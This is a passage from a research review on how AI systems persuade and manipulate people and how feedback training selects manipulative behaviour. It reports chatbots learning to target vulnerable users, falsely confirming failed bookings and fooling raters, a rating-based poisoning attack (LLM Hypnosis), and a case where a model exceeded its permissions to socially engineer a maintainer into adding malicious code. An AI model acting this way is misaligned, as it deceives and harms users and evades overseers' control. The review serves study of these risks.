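Instructing the models to give only accurate information greatly weakened their case for the conspiracies. This fits with the result from political issues, where both sides usually have plenty of true facts and inventing more adds little, whereas a model arguing for something false soon runs out of accurate material. Costello and colleagues also found that GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracies, and that later corrections undid the damage. The models could mislead people after general training alone, without practice, so protection had to come from instructions and refusals.

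Akbulut and colleagues tested manipulation by giving Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy or steering savings into a riskier fund. For some participants, they also told it to use manipulative tactics such as guilt, fear, false promises and invented urgency. For others, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive. In the policy conversations, 30.3 per cent of its replies contained at least one of eight manipulative tactics when it was told to use them, compared with 8.8 per cent when it was not.

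In the policy experiments, the version instructed to manipulate people did no better than the version given only a goal, though both changed more minds and won more petition signatures than one-sided information cards did. In the finance experiments, the instructions to manipulate helped on one of four measures. In the health experiments, they led more people to switch their preferred supplement, while the version given only a goal was worse than the cards at strengthening the preferences people already had.

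Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change in belief, while disparaging outsiders and sowing doubt about a person's surroundings were correlated with more. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting. Still, they suggest that a model can learn many manipulative tactics from human writing, but needs outcome signals to learn reliably which ones work.

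### Newer models against human experts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the 2025 study, compared newer models with human persuaders. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, and the models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In the two main experiments, the models moved opinions an average of 13.9 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. Random members of the public managed 4.7 points, winners of an online persuasion tournament 7.2 and elite competitive debaters 8.3. Professional canvassers, in a third experiment, managed 6.9.

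The difference between 13.9 points and the best GPT-4o's 11.8 doesn't show that newer models persuade better, because the debaters had chosen the issues they expected to argue most persuasively and conversations lasted about 14 minutes instead of nine. The researchers also told the models to supply information, which had worked best in the earlier experiments. So although the models had no persuasion training, their instructions already drew on tens of thousands of outcomes from conversations with people.

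Forty-three of the debaters also received feedback when they came back for eight hours of coaching. They could see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person and what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote more and used more facts, but they improved by only one point, which could be chance. Like the models from OpenAI and xAI, they started out very skilled and gained little from seeing outcomes.

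Speed explains much of the models' lead. They wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, whereas debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. This complicates the idea that keeping models of humans out of AI systems would make those systems poor persuaders. A system that could quickly present many facts might persuade well with only a crude model of how people think, though it would still have to select facts relevant to the listener's opinion.

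The researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### From opinions to actions

Changes in people's opinions are a poor guide to whether they will act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first and 19.7 in the second. About 100 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the larger effect.

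A version's effect on opinions was almost unrelated to its effect on petition signatures, with a correlation of 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type. In the second experiment, the instruction to give information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for winning signatures, with an effect of 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies won the most signatures, with an effect of 23.7 points. The models mostly changed the opinions of people who didn't support the petition and won signatures from people who already did.

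A reward model trained on 56,283 changes of opinion might therefore not help the system get more signatures. But the system might not need one, since all eight strategies came from published research and worked without any training on signatures.

The result was similar for donations. In the last of the experiments against human experts, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6, talking to a professional canvasser, or having a neutral chat. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the neutral chat, the model raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

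### How far the results carry over

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that these abilities have had no visible effect outside experiments, even though every campaign and intelligence agency can use the models. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks that AI probably doesn't yet out-persuade professionals outside the lab, and that researchers understand its persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity. The participants in these experiments had agreed to take part for pay. Outside a survey, most people won't spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a chatbot, and the effects of campaign advertisements can be much smaller in the field than in a survey.

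Limited attention protects voters better than it protects reviewers, because a voter can close the chat, while the transit engineer has to read whatever the program submits, much like a paid participant in the experiments. Expertise ought to help the engineer resist persuasion, but the participants were ordinary adults, so the results don't show how much it helps.

*What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes a case from the UK AI Security Institute's own testing. A model working on a cybersecurity challenge that summer went beyond what it had permission to do. It used social engineering to try to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project, who decides which changes to accept, to add malicious code.

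## When is a small number of outcome signals enough?

Language models can persuade people before receiving any feedback on what works. So feedback often only has to make a model do more of what it already does occasionally, which takes far fewer outcome signals than teaching it something new.

### Selecting a behaviour and building one

Suppose a system produces an exploit in 1 of every 100 outputs. People approve the exploit half the time and approve ordinary outputs 5 per cent of the time. After each batch, developers train the system to imitate whatever people approved. A batch of 1,000 outputs contains about ten exploits, of which people approve five, and 990 ordinary outputs, of which they approve about 50. Exploits are therefore about 9 per cent of the approved outputs, and about 9 per cent of the next batch. A second batch of only about 110 outputs contains another five approved exploits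 and about five approved ordinary outputs, so after training on it the system produces the exploit about half the time. The two batches take about 1,100 interactions.

Now suppose the exploit appears in 1 of every 10 million outputs. A batch of 1,000 will almost certainly not contain it, and people can't approve an output they never see. The first batch needs 100 million outputs to contain five approved exploits, and training on it makes the exploit only ten times as common. It takes seven batches and about 111 million interactions for the exploit to make up half of all outputs.

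In the first case, the system already produces the behaviour and feedback selects it, while in the second the behaviour is so rare that feedback effectively has to create it.

A system needs far fewer interactions to build a manipulative behaviour when it can get there through milder versions. Suppose 1 output in 100 is slightly manipulative and people prefer it. Once the system mostly produces outputs like that, 1 in 100 of its new outputs may go a little further, and people may prefer those too. If each step has the same advantage over the last as in the first example, four steps take about 4,400 interactions and lead to a behaviour that might originally have appeared once in 100 million outputs. This works best when people compare outputs with one another, because under a pass mark, further steps are no longer rewarded once nearly every output passes.

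A system's prior therefore largely determines which kind of search it faces. A model trained on human writing will sometimes flatter people without encouragement, so the flattering GPT-4o update was probably a case of selection of a behavior the model already had. The same arithmetic applies when the signal is a developer's choice between two versions.

### Training a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down

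Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran the most detailed test of how quickly feedback can bring out manipulation, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and trained it further on ratings from simulated users in four settings where they expected problems.

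| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user wants support for a harmful habit, such as gambling or violence | Encourage the habit, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking assistance | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | Claim that the booking succeeded, carry on as if nothing had happened, or talk the user out of booking |
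| Action advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and will enjoy it if they do | Leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
| Political questions | A user's wording reveals their politics, and they ask for the chatbot's opinion | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In each round of training, the chatbot had a new set of conversations with another language model, usually a second copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which played the user and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The researchers gave a thumbs-up to the highest-rated 1/16 of conversations and a thumbs-down to the lowest-rated 1/16, and discarded the rest. They then trained the chatbot to produce more replies like the first group and fewer like the second, and used the new version in the next round. The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), can learn from separate good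 and bad examples, so it suits the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that companies collect from users.

The chatbot learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds, which became more extreme as training continued. This surprised Williams and colleagues, because the original model almost always behaved well outside the action-advice setting, and the highest-rated replies often contradicted its safety training. Their method also doesn't seek out unusual replies and can learn only from what the current version of the chatbot writes.

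A later variation helps to explain the speed. The researchers' blog post, also called *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, describes using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. In the therapy setting, the chatbot still learned to encourage harmful habits, and eventually the filter rejected almost everything it wrote. The researchers think this happened because, even among the replies that passed the filter, slightly more harmful ones received higher ratings, and the chatbot extrapolated from that difference. If they are right, feedback can produce an extreme behaviour by rewarding only milder versions of it.

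### Targeting two per cent of users

In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. This is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would rate a difficult truth above encouragement to keep gambling. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into two groups. Vulnerable users depended heavily on the chatbot and rewarded it for endorsing their habits, while the others were independent and rewarded it for discouraging their habits. The chatbot saw notes about each user's background and character.

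When only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while treating almost everyone else properly. In one example, two versions of a restaurant owner called Mateo, who shouts at his staff and his wife, send the chatbot the same message. They have the same age, job and history, but the second Mateo's notes describe him as someone who thinks the chatbot is never wrong. The chatbot praised the first Mateo for facing up to his anger and offered to help him find its causes. It told the second that his family and staff were weak and that he should dominate them.

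According to the blog post, the chatbot treated vulnerable users almost as badly when they were 2 per cent of the population as when they were much more common. The post suggests that the number of conversations with vulnerable users matters more than their share of the total, just as a model can learn about Paris even if very little of its training text is about it.

Each round of training seems to have included few conversations with vulnerable users. Williams and colleagues list 160 starting situations per environment in each round, with one conversation from each. If "environment" means one of the 12 therapy topics, a round had 1,920 conversations. If the vulnerable and independent versions of each topic count separately, it had 3,840. Both figures fit the blog post's description of "thousands of conversations" per round. Two per cent of these would be about 40 to 80 conversations with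 vulnerable users.

Each therapy conversation consisted of one message and one reply, so it would count as one interaction if the user were a real person. An eighth of the conversations received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which gave 240 to 480 outcome signals per round. If vulnerable users' conversations were as likely as others to be rated, they supplied only about five to ten of those signals per round.

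The number of conversations in a whole training run was also limited, because the researchers never used a starting situation twice in the same run and had 3,200 for each topic and kind of user. A run with 2 per cent vulnerable users could therefore include at most about 39,000 conversations, fewer than 800 of them with vulnerable users.

These numbers also put a rough limit on how rare the behaviour could have been at the start. With 40 to 80 vulnerable conversations in a round, a reply that the chatbot gives to vulnerable users one time in 1,000 would turn up only once every 13 to 25 rounds. For the chatbot to learn the harmful replies within a few rounds, they or milder versions of them would have to be much more common. According to the blog post, the untrained model was already causing some mild harm in the therapy setting, so there was some harmful behaviour for training to reinforce.

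The chatbot did not need to understand what made someone vulnerable. In a follow-up experiment, half the users were vulnerable, and the only difference in the notes was that the vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target people who liked red, and it did so faster than when the notes described some users as gullible. Williams and colleagues suspect that the word "gullible" makes a safety-trained model more careful at first. The chatbot must have learned from the ratings that people who liked red were easy to manipulate, because no text about psychology would have taught it that.

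When the notes and opening messages were identical for both kinds of user, the chatbot could tell them apart only during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with vulnerable users and 20 per cent of conversations with the others, so its targeting was less precise than when the notes contained a cue.

### How far simulated users can stand in for real ones

All the users in this experiment were simulated, so the conversations were not human interactions. The simulated users were also unusually easy to learn from. In the overspending conversations, for instance, the researchers told the rating model that a vulnerable user wanted the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend. Every vulnerable user in that group had the same weakness, and the researchers averaged over the rating model's possible answers, which removed much of the random noise. Real people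 with the same weakness would react less consistently, so the chatbot would need more conversations to learn the pattern.

Real users also give feedback less often. The researchers labelled one conversation in eight, whereas users of Meta's assistant gave a heart to about one reply in a thousand. At that rate, collecting the 120 to 240 thumbs-up used in one round would take 120,000 to 240,000 replies, and five rounds would take roughly a million. A small company might struggle to collect that many replies, but a popular assistant would not.

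Williams and colleagues argue that their result matters as long as a small minority of real users give this kind of feedback. They also expected stronger manipulation from a training method that explored more effectively, since theirs relied on random variation in the chatbot's replies. They tried a harder search by training on conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable, and the chatbot was not significantly more harmful than after training on one or two turns. They attribute this to their method working poorly over long conversations.

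There is some suggestive evidence outside the laboratory. The best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback, including Chai Research's app. The conversations in one of those cases resemble those in the experiment, but nobody has established that training on feedback caused the chatbots' behavior.

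The evidence from real people is firmer for a less dramatic form of manipulation. Wen and colleagues (2024) found that training on human feedback can teach language models to convince evaluators that wrong answers to factual and coding questions are right. Williams and colleagues consider this a conservative estimate of what could happen with ordinary users. A model usually has no information about the paid evaluator who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on evaluators in general, but it may have notes from earlier conversations with a user.

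### How much one person's ratings can change

A few hundred ratings can also change what a model tells everyone. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed this by imitating a malicious user who can type prompts and click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but cannot edit the model's answers or its training data. One experiment aimed to make the model present a made-up African jungle animal, the wag, as real.

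A model would almost never describe a wag unprompted, so an attacker who waited for it to do so would face a case of building. The attacker turns this into a case of selection by asking the model to flip a coin and, depending on the result, reply either that the wag is an animal that likes apples or that it is not a recognised species. The attacker then gives a thumbs-up to the first reply, which is false, and a thumbs-down to the second. When Hillel and colleagues tried prompts of this kind on three models, before any training took place, the models gave the false reply between 43 and 68 per cent of the time.

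Hillel and colleagues then trained Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter model, on 2,000 rated examples, 200 of which came from the attack. They tested it on questions that offered a true and a false answer and did not mention a coin. Before training, the model chose the false answer 5 per cent of the time. This rose to 51 per cent after training, or 65 per cent when the attacker had also included a question such as "What is a Wag?" in each prompt.

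These results are weaker than they look. A model guessing at random between two answers would choose the false one half the time, so 51 per cent means that the model no longer favoured the true answer but barely favoured the false one. When Hillel and colleagues asked it open questions about the invented animal, it kept giving its original answers, even in tests with up to 2,000 malicious examples. In a preliminary test with 5,000 malicious examples out of 10,000, it gave the false answer 16 per cent of the time.

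The attack worked much better when it promoted a behaviour the model had already learned. Another version rewarded code that skips a standard security check when connecting to a website. With the same 200 malicious examples, the model wrote the insecure code in 60 per cent of its answers to open programming requests. Hillel and colleagues conclude that shifting a model towards another behaviour it has already learned is easier than overriding its existing knowledge with a new concept.

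The ratings supplied very little of the content in either case. Two hundred thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings carry at most 200 bits, which is too little to write out a false description of an animal. The attacker's prompts contained the description, and the ratings only indicated which of two replies to favour.

As with the vulnerable therapy users, the number of malicious examples mattered more than their share of the training data. In an experiment on false financial news, training Zephyr on 100 malicious examples mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones raised the rate at which it chose the false headline from 34 to 73 per cent. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the malicious examples all push the model in the same direction, while the ordinary ones push it in unrelated directions and so do little to counteract them. They cite a similar result from Souly and colleagues (2025), who found that the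 number of malicious documents needed to corrupt a language model stays nearly constant as its training data grow.

The choice of training method may matter more than Hillel and colleagues allow. They obtained these results with KTO, the method that Williams and colleagues adapted. With Direct Preference Optimization, a common alternative that learns from pairs of answers, they report figures of 11 per cent on the two-choice questions and 5 per cent on the open ones. They call these figures comparable, but both are far below the 51 and 65 per cent reported for KTO.

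### What these systems already knew

All of these experiments, like the large commercial systems, started from language models, so they can't show how many interactions a blind search would need. Llama-3-8B-Instruct could already write a message telling someone with a gambling habit that a big win was coming, and the ratings taught it when to do so. Zephyr could already write insecure code. The users who liked red are a partial exception, because the chatbot learned from the ratings whom to target, but it could already write the encouraging words.

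An experiment can show that blind search works with few outcome signals only if the system starts out knowing nothing about people. A 2017 experiment with a simulated robot hand comes close. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) includes it in a collection of 26 cases in which AI systems surprised their developers. The program controlling the hand began by moving it at random. People watched videos of its attempts and judged which ones looked more like grasping an object. The program learned to put the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand appeared to be holding the object without touching it.

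The training method came from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. A person sees two clips, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A reward model learns to give each moment of a clip a score, and the scores in each clip add up to totals *R*₁ and *R*₂. It then predicts that the person will prefer the first clip with probability

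e^*R*₁ / (e^*R*₁ + e^*R*₂).

If the reward model gives two clips equal total scores, it predicts a 50 per cent chance that a person will prefer the first. If the first clip's total is higher by two, the predicted chance is about 88 per cent. The program practises in the simulator to raise its predicted score. Meanwhile, people compare clips of its latest attempts, and the reward model learns from their answers.

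Christiano and colleagues used 700 human comparisons to teach simulated robots a set of eight standard tasks, such as balancing a pole. Each comparison took a person three to five seconds, so all 700 took between 35 minutes and an hour. Some new behaviours, such as a backflip, needed about an hour of feedback, or roughly 700 to 1,200 comparisons. The hand's trick probably took a similar number. The program needed vast amounts of practice, but people gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of it.

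The program started with no knowledge of people. Its reward model became a model of them, but everything in that model came from the comparisons. The program had no concept of a camera or of someone being fooled. The people judging it rewarded whatever looked like grasping, and many positions look like grasping from a single camera angle.

Simple geometry gives a rough idea of how common those positions are. Imagine a space 50 centimetres wide, deep and high, with the object in the middle. A hand placed at random has about one chance in 15,600 of being within a centimetre of the object in all three directions. It has about one chance in 1,300 of lining up with the object in the camera's view while being too close to the camera to touch the object. False grasps are therefore about 12 times as common as true ones, and true ones also require the fingers to close properly. A program moving at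 random would find the exploit well before it found a true grasp.

### Errors that no reviewer checks

The robot hand shows that exploits can be common even for a system that knows nothing about people, as long as the people judging it can't see whether it succeeded. Users in the booking experiment also couldn't see that the booking had failed. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the study, Carroll explains that this is why all of them could be manipulated, while only some of the therapy users could be.

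A far simpler program could exploit that. Suppose it has no knowledge of language and can only send one of two fixed messages, "your booking is confirmed" or "your booking has failed", both written for honest use. The booking tool has failed, so the confirmation is now an exploit, and the program picks between the two messages at random. If users approve the false confirmation 50 per cent of the time and the honest message 5 per cent of the time, the program would learn to send the false confirmation after about 24 interactions, 12 for each message.

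The transit program could find such an exploit nearly as quickly. Suppose each design includes a table of 100 costs, and the engineers always check the same 20. If the program leaves out one cost at random, the network looks cheaper, and four times out of five the engineers don't notice. If the missing cost is large enough to raise approval from 5 to 50 per cent, the program needs about 15 reviews to find and confirm the trick. The same simple count gave 12,000 reviews when exploits were one in 1,000.

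Even a common exploit takes thousands of reviews to confirm if it barely raises approval. Unchecked errors that make no difference to approval will get through review, but feedback won't make them more common.

Blind search also finds some kinds of exploit more easily than others. It can easily find those that rely on something people can't check, such as hiding a cost or blocking a camera. Persuading Mateo that his family deserves his anger relies on a weakness in his judgement, and requires sentences that a program without language would almost never produce. A system that knows little about people could therefore learn the first kind of exploit quickly but fail to learn the second.

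Reviewers can make the first kind harder to find by varying what they check. If the engineers always check the same 20 costs, the program can gradually learn which 80 are safe to leave out, and can then drop ten of them without being caught. If they check a random 20 each time, no cost is always safe to leave out, and a design with ten costs missing gets past them only about one time in ten.

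## Can simulated people replace real ones in the search?

A *simulated person* is a program that stands in for a human respondent during search or training. The transit program would avoid most of its afternoon-long reviews by real engineers if it could practise on simulated ones. The recurrent networks in the choice experiments and the simulated users in the therapy experiment both served as simulated people. If a simulated person responds much as real people would, a search can run millions of trials on it and show people only the best result.

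We can then infer little from the number of human interactions about how much searching took place. Suppose the program tries a million layouts on a simulated engineer and submits the best one. The city's records would show one design and one afternoon of review, the same as if the program had submitted its first idea.

### Where errors enter the loop

In each round of the loop, the simulated person responds to a batch of outputs, a rule scores the responses, and the persuading system trains on the scores. Real people are involved before the loop, because the simulated person learned from their behaviour or writing, and after it, if anyone tests the trained system on them.

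The simulated person may have been trained on data from people unlike those who will see the output, or may respond to things that real people ignore. The scoring rule may count stated opinions when the goal is a purchase. As in the choice experiments, a search for the highest score tends to favour outputs that score well because of these errors.

Suppose an output's simulated score is its true effect on people plus an unrelated error, and both follow bell curves. If *r* is the correlation between scores and true effects, then on average *r*² of the highest-scoring output's apparent advantage is real. That is 72 per cent when *r* is 0.85 and 9 per cent when *r* is 0.3.

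Even a poor simulation can save many interactions, however, because individual human ratings are so noisy. To rank outputs as well as the simulation does, a researcher would have to show each one to about

*n* = *r*² / (1 − *r*²) × σ² / τ²

people, where σ is the standard deviation of people's ratings and τ is the standard deviation of the outputs' true effects. In the UK study of political persuasion, σ was roughly 16 points. If τ is one point, a simulation with *r* = 0.3 is worth about 25 people per output, or 25,000 people for 1,000 outputs. With *r* = 0.85 it is worth about 670 people per output.

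This calculation fails when a simulation has a gross flaw. Suppose the simulated engineer approves any design containing the words "fully costed", which no real engineer would do. A short search may miss the phrase, but a long one will probably find it, and training will then put it in every design, regardless of merit. More searching makes the program worse at persuading real engineers while its score in the simulation keeps rising.

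### Persuaders trained on simulated audiences

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model to change the opinions of a simulated listener. The listener was a fixed eight-billion-parameter Llama model that rated its opinion of a claim on a seven-point scale. The persuader was rewarded when that rating moved in the desired direction. It trained on about 2,700 instances drawn from online debates and earlier persuasion research. Both models had already learned about people from human writing.

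Three rounds of argument moved the listener by an average of 0.21 points before training and 0.38 after. Cheng and You then tested the persuader on two other listeners to see whether it had only learned the quirks of the one it trained with. The table gives the results for one of their two training algorithms.

| Simulated listener | Shift before training | Shift after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters (used in training) | 0.21 | 0.38 |
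| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 1.34 | 1.67 |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 0.80 | 0.86 |

Some of the improvement carried over. But the untrained persuader moved Mistral more than a point further than it moved Llama, a difference more than six times the gain from training. Predictions of how far a real person would move would therefore differ greatly depending on which listener was used, and the experiment doesn't show which is closest to a person.

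People took part only as judges of the simulation. Forty-five read 149 conversations in which a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, tried to persuade the Llama listener, and they mostly found the listener's changes of opinion reasonable. Cheng and You did not test the trained persuader on people.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested one of their trained models on real people. They had trained two language models of about eight billion parameters, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about news stories. For each of 1,024 products, candidates or articles, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people chose between them. GPT-4o-mini played all 20, using a short biography for each. The paper's example biographies are of film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

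The models then learned to imitate the versions most of the audience preferred. In a variant called text feedback, they also learned to predict the reasons each simulated person gave. One pass through the items used 20,480 simulated choices for each model and task, and a training run took one or two hours on a single processor.

El and Zou told the models to stay faithful to the facts, then had GPT-4o check the outputs for several kinds of problem. In the table, "invented figures", which the researchers call disinformation, are numbers that did not appear in the source material. The gain is how far the trained model's share of simulated choices rose above 50 per cent.

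| Task, with text feedback | Qwen: gain | Qwen: problem outputs | Llama: gain | Llama: problem outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.5 points | 0.9% to 1.3% | 5.9 points | 2.3% to 2.6% |
| Elections: populist language | 3.0 points | 26.7% to 29.9% | 4.9 points | 23.0% to 25.0% |
| Elections: invented figures | 3.0 points | 5.7% to 7.2% | 4.9 points | 5.1% to 6.4% |
| Social media: invented figures | 7.5 points | 1.7% to 4.8% | 2.4 points | 7.8% to 5.5% |
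| Social media: encouraging unsafe acts | 7.5 points | 1.6% to 1.9% | 2.4 points | 1.0% to 1.4% |

The paper's abstract reports most of these changes as relative increases, which makes some sound larger than they are. For example, a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing is about three more misleading pitches in 1,024. The clearest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where the number with invented figures rose from about 17 to 49, but Llama's posts became more accurate.

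The harms also depended on the simulated audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with listeners described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Populist language and misleading pitches again became more common, but the frequency of invented figures in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

In the test on people, 38 participants made 925 choices between pitches by Llama trained with text feedback and pitches by the untrained model, covering 49 products. They chose the trained model's pitch 56.2 per cent of the time, 6.2 points above an even split and close to the 5.9 points in simulation. So a search that used no human responses produced pitches that people preferred.

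The match is less certain than it looks because El and Zou treated all 925 choices as independent. About 19 people judged each pair of pitches, and their choices about the same pair were probably correlated. If that correlation were 0.2, the test statistic would fall from 3.78 to about 1.8, just below the usual threshold of 1.96.

The result also does not show that people fall for the deception. At a rate of 2.6 per cent, only one or two of the 49 pitches would be misleading, too few to explain a six-point gain. The researchers did not test the campaign statements or the social media posts on people. They suggest that real users might know enough to penalise invented facts that a simulated audience may miss.

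### How well language models predict experiments

A simulated audience is useful for a search only if it can predict which outputs will affect real people more. In the 2024 working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond to the materials from 70 survey experiments. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, which was at least as good as human forecasters achieved.

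The version published in 2026, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4's predictions still correlated strongly with the results of studies that were not yet public when its training data ended, so memorization alone doesn't explain the correlation. But the model systematically overestimated effect sizes. Its predictions were also less accurate for 15 megastudies, although pooled expert predictions were about as inaccurate. A megastudy compares many ways of achieving the same thing, so it is closer to a search than a typical experiment is.

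Behaviour outside surveys is harder to predict on some topics. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments with 78 per cent accuracy, but their method did particularly poorly on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* concludes that replacing participants with simulated responses sometimes works but is unreliable.

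Developers can improve the predictions with more human data. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 2.9 million responses from 400,491 people in 210 experiments. For studies outside the training set, its predictions were 26 per cent closer to the distribution of people's answers than the original model's.

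### Simulating a change of mind

The experiments in these archives mostly showed people fixed materials, whereas a conversation gives a persuader many chances to find a weakness in its simulated listener. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people after each message from GPT-5 how much they believed a claim. They grouped 84 people by how their answers changed over the conversation. For 44 of them, belief barely changed. For the other 40, it changed a lot early in the conversation and then partly returned to where it started.

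The researchers built three simulated listeners to compare with these people. One was a language model told only to play someone with a given starting belief. They told another which related beliefs bear on the claim. The last kept its beliefs in a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities in which, for example, believing that short videos shorten attention spans makes the listener more likely to believe that social media are making people stupid. For each message, a language model picked out the separate arguments, the network adjusted its probabilities, and the language model wrote a reply that reflected them.

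GPT-5.4 then read 50 conversations of each kind and scored how human the listener seemed, from 0 to 100. The Bayesian listener scored 81.3 and real people 80.0, while the two prompted listeners scored 64.7 and 64.2. These are a language model's ratings of how human the belief change looks, so they are weak evidence by themselves. Moore and colleagues also compared each listener's final beliefs with those of people who started with similar beliefs about one claim. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average errors were almost the same, at 0.143 for the Bayesian listener and 0.145 for both prompted ones.

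A test with a deliberately bad persuader showed a larger difference. On every turn, this persuader only asserted that the claim was true or false, without giving a reason. In one conversation about internet censorship, this shifted the plainly prompted listener's belief by 89 points out of 100, while GPT-5's arguments shifted it by less than one. Ranked against five leading language models, the bad persuader came second with the plainly prompted listener, first with the one with information about related beliefs, and last with the Bayesian listener.

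A search against either prompted listener could therefore produce a persuader that repeats itself instead of arguing. Moore and colleagues did not test bare repetition on people, but few people would give up an opinion just because a chatbot contradicted it four times. The researchers also leave it to future work to test whether persuaders that do well in simulation do well with people.

One problem with simulated people is that a prompted model may behave like one kind of listener, whereas real people weigh evidence in different ways. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce this variety with equations from psychology and economics. In their simulations, built from trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, one side presented evidence and the other decided whether the defendant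 was guilty.

One of the equations, Grether's α–β model, can be written for a verdict as

odds of guilt after the evidence = (odds before)^α × (strength of evidence)^β.

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the defendant were guilty than if they were innocent. When α and β are both 1, this is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities. Suppose a juror starts with a 20 per cent belief in guilt, or odds of 0.25, and hears evidence with a strength of 4. Bayes' rule raises the belief to 50 per cent. A juror who underreacts to evidence, with β at 0.5, reaches only 33 per cent. One who gives too little weight to the starting odds, with α at 0.5, reaches 67 per cent.

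Large models could roughly follow such equations when told to, but small ones could not, so Cheng and colleagues trained the small models with a reward for matching the equation's answer. This reduced their average error by 26.5 per cent on settings outside the training range. The error was measured against the equation, not against real people's beliefs.

Simulated people came closer to real ones when the equation's values, α and β, were fitted to the verdicts in each of 446 court sessions, which covered 56,623 cases. Stronger models matched the real verdicts about 5 to 9 per cent more often when their instructions contained these values than when they contained a description of a character to play. The comparison favours the equation because its values came from verdicts in the same sessions.

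Cheng and colleagues also trained persuaders on the varied listeners. These persuaders produced 2.5 to 12 per cent more belief change than those trained only on listeners who followed Bayes' rule, even when the new listener was GPT-5-mini. Variety makes it harder for a persuader to succeed by exploiting one listener's flaw. But all the listeners in this test were models, so the results don't show whether the advantage would carry over to people.

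### Altered images that transfer to people

Vision research provides a cleaner test, because researchers run no human trials during the search and many afterwards. A neural network that classifies photographs gives each possible label a probability. Researchers can calculate how to change every pixel slightly to make a wrong label more probable, until the network labels a photograph of a cat as a dog. The changed photograph still looks like a cat to a person.

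In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered photographs to fool ten networks at once, then showed the altered photographs to 38 people. The networks had learned to reproduce the labels people give to photographs, so they were models of humans in a narrow sense. The researchers also blurred each network's input roughly as the eye does.

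Each photograph appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by random patterns, and people pressed a button for one of two labels, such as "cat" or "dog". The alterations changed no pixel by more than 32 steps on the 255-step brightness scale. People made more mistakes when the researchers added the alterations the right way up than when they added them upside down. The increase was probably between 4 and 9 percentage points, according to *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), which appears to describe the same experiment.

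Elsayed and colleagues also showed people photographs that matched neither available label, such as an aeroplane altered so that the networks would classify it as a dog. When people had to choose between "cat" and "dog", they picked the targeted animal more often than chance. But with unlimited time, people generally identified the altered photographs correctly.

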